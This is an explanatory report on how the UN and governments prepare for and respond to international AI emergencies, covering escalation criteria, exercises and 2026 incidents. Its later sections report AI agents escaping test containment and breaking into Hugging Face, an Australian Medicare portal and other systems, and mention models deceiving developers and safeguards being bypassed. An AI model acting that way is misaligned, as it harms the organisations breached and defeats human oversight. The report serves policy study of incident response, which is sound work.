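# How the UN and national governments have responded to AI emergencies

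## What an international AI emergency is and who could respond to it

An international AI emergency is an event in which an AI system harms people in several countries, or is about to, and ordinary procedures are too slow to deal with it. A regulator's inquiry takes months and an exchange of diplomatic notes takes days, while software can spread through hospitals or banks within hours. Since 2023 governments have made scattered preparations, including summits on AI safety, institutes that test advanced models and a scientific panel at the United Nations. In September 2026, after AI companies' own agents had broken into outside organisations, the subject reached the Security Council. It is unclear how well these arrangements would work together in a real emergency.

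### Incidents and emergencies

Most of the concern is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A frontier model this year may be unremarkable next year. Governments took up the word "frontier" in the Bletchley Declaration, which they issued after the first AI safety summit in 2023.

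An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. While a chatbot answers a question with text, an agent may run hundreds of commands, some of them on other people's computers, before anyone looks at what it has done. That leaves people less chance to step in before a failure does harm, a point Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* highlights from the report by Bengio and colleagues.

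An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or, under some definitions, comes close to causing it. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, reserves "incident" for actual harm and calls a near miss an "AI hazard". Harm here means injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The EU's AI Act also requires actual harm for a "serious incident" (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, also covers some cases in which nobody has yet been harmed. These are cases where a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test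 designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. New York has since adopted California's definition. An earlier version of its law set the threshold at 100 people dead or seriously injured, or a billion dollars of damage.

Counting near misses can allow responders to act before harm becomes irreparable. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) tested a set of reporting criteria on ten documented AI incidents and invented variants of them. Criteria that required confirmed harm risked missing events such as the theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that let whoever holds them run the model. By the time anyone can confirm harm from a stolen model, the harm may have spread beyond repair. Incident regimes in other security-critical sectors already treat the precursors of harm as incidents,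 according to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025).

An AI emergency is an AI incident so serious, fast or widespread that ordinary procedures are too slow to handle it. Gomez and colleagues define it similarly, using a three-level scale from The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. An incident is contained and recoverable, an emergency needs immediate national or even international intervention, and a crisis is large-scale harm that often spreads across borders or sectors.

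Suppose a company trains an AI agent to find security holes and lets it practise on an isolated copy of a computer network. Through a flaw in the isolation, the agent gets onto the internet, enters a small software firm's server and copies some passwords. An engineer notices the unusual traffic the same evening, the company switches the agent off, and the firm changes its passwords. This is an AI incident rather than an international emergency. A regulator may want a report and the two companies will have legal issues to settle, but foreign ministers do not need to be told.

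Now suppose the software firm's product manages hospital patient records. The same agent uses the copied passwords to get into hospital systems in Portugal, Kenya and Canada and locks the staff out. Surgeons cancel operations, and ambulances drive on to the next town. Copies of the agent are running on rented computers in a fourth country, and the developer is based in a fifth. The technical fault is still one gap in one seal, but this is an AI emergency that no single government can end.

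Gomez and colleagues give three reasons for taking an incident to the international level. The first is that people in more than one country are already being harmed. The second is that the harm is still spreading through other countries, so somebody has to act there to contain it. Both apply to the hospital case. The third is permanent damage inside a country that others depend on, such as the corruption of a financial dataset that foreign markets use. They give lower priority to cases where alerting other governments would be enough, such as when a country lacks the expertise to investigate a frontier model.

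No government has to follow these proposals. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for starting an emergency response when an AI system escapes human control, the gravest class of events.

### Why it is harder to handle than a cyberattack

Hospitals have lost their records to hackers before, and governments have routines for responding. Several of those routines depend on assumptions that may not hold in the hypothetical case.

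One assumption is that there is an attacker. Here the system belongs to a private company that did not intentionally break any law and may be as alarmed as anyone. The UN is poorly suited to this situation. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, the Security Council was designed for identifiable actors and attributable conduct, and private companies and opaque algorithms make both less clear. The Portuguese, Kenyan and Canadian governments have a more immediate problem because the developer is abroad. Gomez and colleagues warn that an affected state may lack the legal authority or technical means to make a foreign developer fix anything.

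Intent is also unclear. Sanctions, indictments and deterrence all assume that somebody meant to do it. The agent may have locked the hospitals because a criminal had taken it over and told it to, or because doing so was a step towards a goal its developer had set carelessly. It may also be a case of loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, a definition close to the one in the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* distinguishes degrees of severity, separating "deviation" from "bounded" and "strict" loss of control. A hospital director cannot tell from a locked screen which of these has happened, yet the remedy depends on it. A government can arrest a criminal, but if the developer can no longer stop its own agent, responders have to find and shut down every computer the agent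 is running on. Somani and colleagues consider firewalls and malware detection essential in such a case but possibly insufficient, and warn that containment may fail if the system has gained control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

To work out the cause, investigators need records of what the agent did, what its users asked of it and which permissions somebody had changed. The developer holds most of these records but cannot see the harm on the wards. Until someone combines the records with what the hospitals have seen, the evidence may look like two small, unexplained problems in different countries, and nobody may recognise an emergency. Gomez and colleagues make a similar point about stolen weights and weapons-related help, where the company can see the risk arise but not the damage that follows. Sometimes even the developer has no evidence. Gomez and colleagues cite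 an influence campaign linked to Russian military intelligence that left no signal in any AI developer's systems and was found by intelligence services, journalists and media auditors.

All this takes time, and the harm can cross borders before anyone has attributed it to an AI system at all.

Ordinary cyberattacks pose some of the same problems. Ransomware gangs are private too, and governments often need months to attribute an attack. Existing cyber agencies may do reasonably well against AI-enabled attacks of the familiar kind. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) compared the capabilities a government would need in different AI crises, and found that states could rely in part on existing arrangements in cyber and biological scenarios. They judged states least ready for two classes of crisis, one of which was loss of control.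 In the worst of those scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities they had rated had no substitute, so lacking any one of the 12 would defeat the response. They stress that the finding is provisional, because they had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, none more than twice, and the raters were the research team. Still, it fits the invented case, in which the break-in is routine and the hard part is dealing with an agent that nobody can switch off.

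### Who could act

The bodies that might respond differ most in their legal powers. Some can only talk, and others can fine a company or order it to act.

| Body | What it can do in law | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Discuss, investigate, recommend; bind all states under Chapter VII of the UN Charter | Needs a finding of a threat to the peace; five members hold a veto |
| UN General Assembly | Discuss, recommend, create new bodies | Its recommendations do not bind states |
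| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Assess evidence and publish it | Cannot prescribe policy or compel a company to hand over data |
| AI summits | Discuss; issue declarations and collect pledges | Voluntary |
| AI safety institutes | Test advanced models and advise their governments | Access mostly depends on the developer's consent |
| National governments | Bind, investigate and fine companies under their own laws | Weak hold on a developer abroad |
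| European Union | Bind, investigate and fine companies that offer AI in its market | No authority over incidents without a link to that market |

The institutions that cover the most countries rarely have direct power over AI companies. The Security Council has the widest reach, but it acts on companies through states. It could oblige a government to make a developer shut a model down, and the government would then have to do so under its own law. It is also unclear when the Council could act. The NYU Center on International Cooperation lists among the Council's gaps that nobody has worked out what AI means for Article 39, the Charter provision on threats to the peace. For example, the Charter does not settle whether locked hospital systems in three countries would threaten the peace if no state had locked them, so the Council's members would have to decide.

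The governments with the most control over AI developers are those where the developers are based. California requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to its emergency services office within 15 days, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers owe this duty to California, so Kenya's health ministry has no claim under it. China classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and its authorities have in mind catastrophes worse than malfunctioning software ordinarily causes, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The EU comes closest to combining control with international reach, because its rules apply to any product offered in its market, wherever the maker is based. In the invented case, Portugal could turn to the EU if the developer offered its models there, but Canada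 and Kenya could not.

AI safety institutes probably have the best technical knowledge of frontier models outside the companies, but much of their work is testing models before release, and an agent that has already escaped is past that stage.

None of the seven has the job of running an international response. Before the break-ins of 2026, a humanitarian relief worker asked in *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency, and noted that no international body had the task of coordinating a response. Chatham House, a London international affairs institute, has suggested that the UN's office for digital technology could develop protocols for AI incidents that cross borders. The Future Society (2026) found that "response capacity exists on paper only".

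### The five steps of a response

A response to the hospital case would have to go through five steps, whoever leads it. First, somebody, most likely the developer or one of the hospitals, alerts a government, which tells the others. People whom the affected countries trust then assess what the agent is, what it has done and whether it is still running. Third, the governments that matter convene, in the Security Council or elsewhere. Fourth, they decide on an action that somebody is obliged to carry out, such as cutting off the rented computers in the fourth country. Finally, somebody follows up by checking that this happened and that the gap in the seal is closed at other companies too.

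An early failure harms the rest of the response, because governments cannot meet about an event they have not heard of, and they may shut down the wrong computers if they act without a sound assessment. The response can still fail after a good start. For example, three health ministries could learn of the agent within the hour and find that nobody has the authority to stop it.

To assess whether each of these steps exists today, we need to distinguish between powers in the UN Charter, promises made at summits, and actions that governments or the UN have completed.

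## What scenarios and crisis exercises expect governments to do

In the emergency-session scenario, a major AI event leads governments or the UN to meet immediately and take binding decisions. Each of the five response steps depends on conditions that are easy to assume will be met.

| Step | Speed | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Hours, before the harm has spread far | The developer or a victim realises that an AI system is involved | Somebody must tell a government, and that government may tell others |
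| Assessment | A usable answer within about a day | Investigators have both the developer's logs and the victims' records | The affected countries accept the same findings |
| Convening | Ministers or ambassadors meet the same day | They all have the same account of the event | Somebody can call the meeting, and the states that matter attend |
| Decision | Before the system moves to new computers | They know which action would stop the harm | They can bind the state that controls the company or the computers |
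| Follow-up | Days to months | Inspectors can see whether the company complied | Somebody can reopen the matter if it did not |

These conditions conflict because a fast alert goes out before anyone knows much. Gomez and colleagues divide recovery from an AI incident into four questions that take different lengths of time to answer. Responders can usually tell within hours whether they can halt the harmful process. They need days or weeks to learn whether the developer can regain control of the system, and weeks or months to learn whether anyone can restore the damaged models or data. The effect on markets or public trust may stay unclear for years.

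Their solution is to start from the worst case. They rate permanent damage, D, from 0 if everything is recoverable to 1 if nothing is, and base the first decision on the highest D consistent with the early reports. Responders can lower the estimate later, but a government may lose its chance to act if its first estimate is too low.

In *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a scenario posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, decision makers decide before the crisis which harms they will accept and which emergency powers they will use. If they suspect a foreign link, they contact the other state through an existing technical channel before anyone publicly assigns blame.

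### Eight criteria and one invented incident

Someone also has to decide whether an incident concerns other countries. Gomez and colleagues turned this decision into a flowchart with three outcomes: governments escalate the incident and mobilise internationally, send an alert that shares a warning or offers help, or discard the incident. The flowchart uses eight criteria, chosen from 27 candidates. The criteria exclude intent because responders can coordinate without knowing it.

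Suppose a pharmacy chain in Chile uses an AI agent to renew prescriptions. After an update from its developer in Ireland, the agent sometimes doubles the dose. Nine patients go to hospital, and all recover. Pharmacies in Peru and Spain have installed the same update but have reported no cases yet.

| Criterion | Test | Pharmacy case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did an AI system help cause the incident, and is confidence in this high, medium or low? | Yes, with medium confidence, since a pharmacist approved each renewal |
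| 2. Scope | Is the system in an excluded field, such as defence? | No |
| 3. Immediate triggers | Has AI given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Are the weights of a dangerous model stolen and not confirmed as contained? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to stop the system? | No to all three |
| 4. Pattern | Has a related incident with the same root cause occurred within about 30 days (shared technology), 60 days (similar use) or 90 days (similar behaviour in different models)? | No |
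| 5. Severity | Has any recognised type of harm reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale? | No, physical harm is at level 3 (substantial) |
| 6. Spread | Is there confirmed harm in two countries? If not, is harm still spreading along a path that crosses borders, and does containment need action abroad? | Harm only in Chile so far, but the update is still in use and only the Irish developer can withdraw it: escalate |
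| 7. Permanence | Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others? | Not reached |
| 8. Near miss | Would the averted harm have reached level 4 or 5, and could the same fault affect other developers or countries? | Not reached |

If the developer had withdrawn the update everywhere on the first afternoon, the harm would have stopped spreading. The patients recovered, so criterion 7 would not apply either. But a doubled dose can kill, and other companies' agents might make the same mistake, so criterion 8 would produce an alert. The agent that locked hospitals in Portugal, Kenya and Canada would have triggered escalation under criterion 3 before anyone had counted the cancelled operations, because its developer could not show that it was able to stop the agent.

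Criterion 6 looks too loose as written. Confirmed harm in two countries is enough to escalate an incident, however slight the harm, so foreign ministries would receive many minor cases if the criterion were read literally.

Gomez and colleagues ran ten documented incidents through the flowchart. Five escalated, two ended as alerts and three dropped out. One of the five was a Chinese-linked group's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for espionage against infrastructure in several countries. One of the alerts was for an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers had reached about 1.5 million access tokens in the database, and the exposure was contained within hours because they disclosed it.

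The framework's criterion 2 excludes no field, but the team discarded the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets because it was military, which is hard to reconcile with that criterion. They estimated that it would otherwise have been the most severe incident in the set, and they raised the possibility of referring such cases to another body.

Criterion 4 is hard to apply in practice because a single company can reliably spot only incidents that share its technology. To see other patterns, somebody would have to collect reports from all companies. Gomez and colleagues do not specify which institution should do this.

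### The health and nuclear models

The clearest precedent for criterion 3 is the International Health Regulations, the rules under which states report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). States adopted them in 2005, and they took effect in 2007. A national health office asks whether an event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours. States must always report smallpox, wild poliovirus, SARS and new subtypes of human influenza, whatever the answers, and do not have to confirm the cause first.

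The trigger for reporting nuclear accidents is simpler. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, states adopted a convention that requires them to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency of any accident whose radiation could cross a border, even if the damage at home is small. The agency's seven-level incident scale, which runs from "anomaly" to "major accident", followed four years later. It is meant to inform the public, and the duty to notify does not depend on it. An AI regime built the same way would let a government warn its neighbours before experts had agreed how bad the incident was.

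*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that under all these regimes, states commit beforehand to notify and coordinate, use compatible procedures, and have a standing place to meet. The paper also explains why AI is a harder case. Responders may have less time, and they cannot wait for decades of practice to build trust. Incidents are also harder to classify. A laboratory can confirm smallpox, but it is less clear how to classify an AI system that has copied part of itself to an outside server and then stopped. Even the health rules work less well in practice than on paper, because many states cannot fully carry out their formal commitments.

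### What governments would need to have ready

Mengesha's main concern is AI companies' safety policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set thresholds at which a model's abilities trigger stricter safeguards. These policies mostly cover prevention, so a cloud provider or health ministry cannot learn from them what the company would do if prevention failed. The parties might therefore have the important conversations for the first time during a crisis.

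Mengesha attributes this gap to incentives. Everyone benefits from good preparation, but the company that slows its development or pays for standby staff bears the cost. Uncertainty makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players who did not know where a catastrophic threshold lay stopped investing enough to avoid it, even though they understood the stakes and preferred the cooperative outcome.

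The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for them. Each plan would state what would make the organisation act, what it would do, and which resources it had set aside. The authority would look for gaps, such as two agencies that each expect the other to call the developer. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its own plan required it to.

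Mengesha considers global coordination unrealistic while rival states distrust each other, and suggests starting with national registries or bilateral arrangements. That would be quicker, but a registry in the developer's country would help Kenya's hospitals only if someone shared the plans with Kenya. The proposal rests on argument and comparisons with other fields, and Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file plans they cannot or will not carry out.

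Isaak Mengesha also led the August 2026 study of government capabilities, which addressed the related problem of how to prepare without knowing which crisis will come. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Britain did not prepare for a disease that people without symptoms could pass on, such as COVID-19. Mengesha and colleagues therefore chose scenarios for their variety rather than their likelihood. The scenarios covered loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats, and differed within each class on three features, including whether anyone intended the outcome.

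They then rated capabilities, each consisting of an action and a target, such as cutting off a deployed AI system. For each capability in each scenario, they asked whether it was needed, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also scored its effectiveness and the harm from using it, each on a three-point scale.

Coordination ranked high because it helps at least partly in many scenarios and seldom does much damage. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries led under nearly every rule the team tried for setting priorities, including a "no-regret" rule that counts the scenarios where a capability is at least partly effective without severe side effects. The exception was a rule that counted only measures decisive enough to stop the crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of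 scenarios, while containing a deployed system qualified in 32%, the highest share.

The ranking is tentative, and one rating convention may favour coordination. Raters assumed that the capabilities a measure relied on were missing, but that those needed for the next step were in place. They may therefore have credited a well-run meeting with a shutdown that the government could not have ordered.

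Still, the pilot supports some preparation that requires few resources. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments name a lead institution for each class of crisis and check their existing contacts with AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators. Governments could do both without agreeing on which crisis is most likely.

### Exercises with officials

In a tabletop exercise, people play assigned roles in an invented crisis and discuss what to do as it unfolds. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three such exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe, the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, developed them together. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials acted as cabinet members in an AI-enabled crisis.

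RAND, the American policy research organisation that includes RAND Europe, also runs exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains that players face an acute threat to US national or economic security that is also a sign of where AI is heading. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and the group works out what the event means.

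In four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, players formed a simulated Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and had to recommend a US response (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). A larger set of exercises, with ten runs and 119 participants, used a scenario in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus caused a global pandemic (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential*). The participants included senior officials, analysts and subject experts.

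These exercises rehearse national decisions. The European officials acted as a cabinet, and participants in the American exercises considered what the United States should do, even about a pandemic that affected every country. Such exercises can show whether ministers understand an AI crisis and which options they would consider. They test the emergency-session scenario less well, because there a government also has to persuade rivals and get past a possible veto.

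### The call for a General Assembly session

In 2025 a group of experts proposed bringing governments together before an emergency, in a special session of the UN General Assembly. This differs from an emergency special session, which members can call within 24 hours when a veto blocks the Security Council. The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, which consists mainly of former Assembly presidents, had convened the experts to report on AGI. The special session was one of the recommendations in their report, which came out in late May, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025).

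The Council of Presidents has prestige but cannot convene the Assembly itself. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025), a blog post that welcomed the report, compared the Council to Britain's House of Lords, where former members of the Commons often show more wisdom than they did in office.

That August the Assembly established the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). The report's supporters kept in touch with the former presidents. The Millennium Project (2025), a network of futures researchers, announced that its head, Jerome Glenn, and the panel member Mariana Todorova would attend the Council's September meeting in New York. In a 2025 declaration published by the UnitedNations, the Council endorsed a special session to mark the UN's 80th anniversary rather than one on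 AGI. In May 2026, a year after the report, The Millennium Project (2026) still listed the AGI session as a recommendation.

### When there is no single event

Much of this planning relies on an event that people can recognise as a crisis. Mengesha and colleagues preferred scenarios with clear triggers or tangible harm, because these make it easier to tell when a crisis begins. Gomez and colleagues' criteria worked best on incidents with a definite start and a traceable role for AI.

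Real harm may build up without a clear start or a clear cause. One test case used by Gomez and colleagues concerned OpenAI's disclosure that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The problem had no identifiable start, and it was nearly impossible to establish whether a particular user would have come to harm without the chatbot. The case still escalated, but Gomez and colleagues concluded that judging such cases requires comparing rates of harm across many users with a baseline. A government would therefore not learn of this kind of emergency from a single report.

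One argument for preparation is that it also helps when the evidence is ambiguous. Rich Girven, a co-author of RAND's pandemic report, describes preparedness as a discipline that people must practise beforehand, and says the exercises provide feedback in a field that is still largely speculative. Under the escalation criteria, if it is unclear whether AI caused an incident, responders keep the case open and look for more evidence while they work through the other questions.

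Financial regulators have dealt with a similar problem. In the 2010 "flash crash", one large sell order interacted with automated trading strategies and briefly wiped out nearly a trillion dollars of market value within 15 minutes. People still dispute the cause, as Gomez and colleagues note, but regulators could act without settling it because they relied on circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move beyond set limits, whatever the reason.

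This reply is persuasive for the early steps, since governments can warn each other, ask for logs and open a communication channel while the cause is still in dispute. It is less persuasive for binding decisions, because a state asked to shut down one of its own companies' systems will want to know what the system has done. Circuit breakers avoid that dispute because the limits and the power to halt trading are in place before a crash. Gomez and colleagues found that mandatory international rules of this kind remain undeveloped for AI.

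## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and what national governments did

In 2026 governments faced real crises instead of simulated ones. AI agents that American companies were testing or training escaped the environments meant to contain them and entered the systems of public bodies and other companies, where they read or copied data without permission. The damage was slight compared with that in the hospital example, but many of the dates are public, and they show how long each warning took to reach the people who needed it.

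### Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a New York company, hosts AI models and datasets that anyone can download. OpenAI's agents attacked it between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, traced the attack to its own agents, told Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed the attack's origin publicly the next day. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) gives these OpenAI dates.

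So the victim, Hugging Face, raised the alarm, and for a week after the attack it had to investigate without the developer's records. According to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026), the leading American models refused to process the data because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an openly available model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

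As of 22 July, the US Office of the National Cyber Director, the cyber defence agency CISA and the National Security Agency had not answered questions about the incident, according to Geo News. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for safety testing and incident disclosure to be mandatory. On 23 July, the White House was monitoring the incident, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026).

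Hugging Face, the victim, made the most specific demand. On 25 July its chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI for complete records of the agent so that independent researchers could investigate. OpenAI replied that it was conducting its own review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). By 30 July OpenAI had disclosed that the agent had also accessed four other public services (Abdullahi, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*).

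OpenAI published its report on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their own reports the same day. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The fullest public assessments came from the developer and two private organisations, though governments may have known more than they said.

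### The Australian health portal

By then OpenAI knew of another break-in. One of its agents, while researching medical spending, had got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare's systems, had not noticed.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

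| Date in 2026 | Days since the break-in | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | 0 | The agent enters the portal (early on 19 June in Australia) |
| By 12 August | 55 | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
| 10 September | 84 | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | 85 | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | 89 | The agency confirms the security hole |
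| About 19 September | 93 | The prime minister's office and the national cyber and AI safety bodies learn of it |
| 23 September | 97 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

Official notice came by email 83 days after the break-in, using Australian dates for both. The usual count of 84 days uses the American date for the break-in.

OpenAI had sent its email to a public address for reporting security problems, and nobody at the agency read it for almost 36 hours. A weekend and then the technical checks followed. The documents also show that Australian government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready.

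OpenAI could have told the Australian government about the incident in early September, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister. The government received formal notice only a week after that meeting, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident weeks before the meeting.

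OpenAI said it had wanted more facts first. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). The health regulations described earlier are based on the same idea. Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email.

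### Other cases

OpenAI found the Australian break-in while reviewing old tests after the Hugging Face attack. By October it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents had acted against their users' intentions. At least five of the websites involved belonged to Australian federal or state governments.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It disclosed a fourth case in September. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian hearing that the company had looked for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none.

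In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed some American government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Probing a site is less serious than breaking into it, but the US government was now a possible victim as well as the authority with the most control over the company.

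The American and Australian cases together would probably have passed Gomez and colleagues' sixth test, under which an incident is escalated once two countries have confirmed harm. The subject reached the Security Council on the day Albanese spoke, but almost everything else governments did was at the national level.

| Government | Orders to a company | Inquiries | Voluntary deals | Plans and new powers |
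|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | None known | Parliamentary hearings, rapid review | None known | AI regulator, reporting duty, possible criminal offence |
| United States | Suspension of foreign access to two Anthropic models in June | Senate, Federal Trade Commission | Limited release of an OpenAI model, White House Accord | Super Intelligence Force |
| European Union | None known | Power to demand information | Code of practice | Enforcement powers since 2 August |
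| United Kingdom | None known | Model tests, parliamentary committee | None known | No frontier AI bill listed in September |
| China | None known | None known | Safety commitments by AI companies | Emergency guidelines, incident channel with the US |

### Australia

Australia was the only one of these governments to respond to the break-ins with a public review of its own rules. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) set up the rapid review the day after Albanese's announcement. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* required the reviewers to judge whether existing laws, responsibilities and channels for sharing information were fit for a cyber incident involving AI. The reviewers also had to consider what AI companies should have to report, and whether existing offences and penalties were strong enough to deter such incidents.

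An obvious weakness of the review was that Services Australia took part in it, even though the agency's handling of the email was one of the things to examine. The Australian Signals Directorate, which is responsible for cyber defence, and the Australian AI Safety Institute also took part. An inquiry by the agencies involved can be quick, because they already hold the records, but outsiders have reason to want those records published.

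Parliament provided some outside scrutiny when a joint committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear and sent Kwon, who began with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said the company would now notify affected parties immediately and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Information Age reported that the search covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than half a million US dollars a day. No Australian agency could have carried it out, since the data belongs to OpenAI, so a government that wants to know how many of its systems an agent has entered has to rely on the company to search.

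Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome a duty to report. The government had raised the idea soon after the disclosure, as part of AI laws that could start in 2027 (The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026)).

On 10 November Albanese published the review's 18 recommendations and said the government accepted them all. He and his ministers announced a dedicated AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties on companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to quickly report incidents to the government. The AI Safety Institute would do the testing. Information Age reported these details in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

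The recommendations are weaker than the headlines suggested. Under Recommendation 3, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the government would "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Accepting it commits the government only to considering a reporting duty, which parliament or a regulator would still have to create. The ministers' announcement went further but did not itself create the duty. HeadTopics noted that the length of any reporting period was unclear and that companies reporting on time were expected to get some protection from penalties.

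A strict reporting deadline that ran from the moment of discovery would have dealt with only part of the 93-day delay before the prime minister's office heard of the break-in. Up to 55 days passed before OpenAI had documented the break-in, at least 29 passed while the company knew and said nothing, and the last nine passed inside the Australian government. The deadline would have dealt with the 29 days. It would not have shortened the 55, which depend on how closely a company watches its own agents, and the nine could easily recur if a report went to the wrong inbox.

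Criminal law was another gap. The review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose models do harm that they did not take reasonable steps to stop. The offence would apply even if an agent's developer had intended nothing illegal. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

It is less clear whether OpenAI broke the law as it stood. In October the government was still considering the question. By November HeadTopics was describing the break-in as lawful and OpenAI as unlikely to face consequences. The Australian Federal Police said it was not investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime, which leaves open whether a court would have found one. Information Age noted that Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken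 no law.

The government withheld the full review, and Albanese suggested it did so for national security. Marles said the report showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place", a claim outsiders cannot check without the report. The documents behind the timeline came out on 23 November only because Senator Fatima Payman had asked for them.

The Australian government acted fastest on its own computers. In October, security researchers used AI to find serious flaws in a widely used programming language. Several government websites went offline for urgent repairs, which officials could arrange without a foreign company's cooperation.

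### The United States

The US government issued the strongest order of the year before the break-ins came to light, and for a different reason. On 9 June, Anthropic released two closely related models. Mythos 5 was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and Fable 5 was a version with extra safeguards for the general public. Three days later, the Commerce Department put both under export controls. According to Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, the order followed reports that officials had found ways around the safeguards.

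An export control normally requires a company to get a licence before sending a listed product abroad or, in some cases, giving a foreigner access to it at home. This order required Anthropic to suspend all use by foreign nationals, including those it employed. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, traced the alarm to Amazon, which had found what the government considered a way to get Mythos-level abilities out of Fable. Anthropic disagreed, saying that the weaknesses were minor and that other publicly available models had similar ones.

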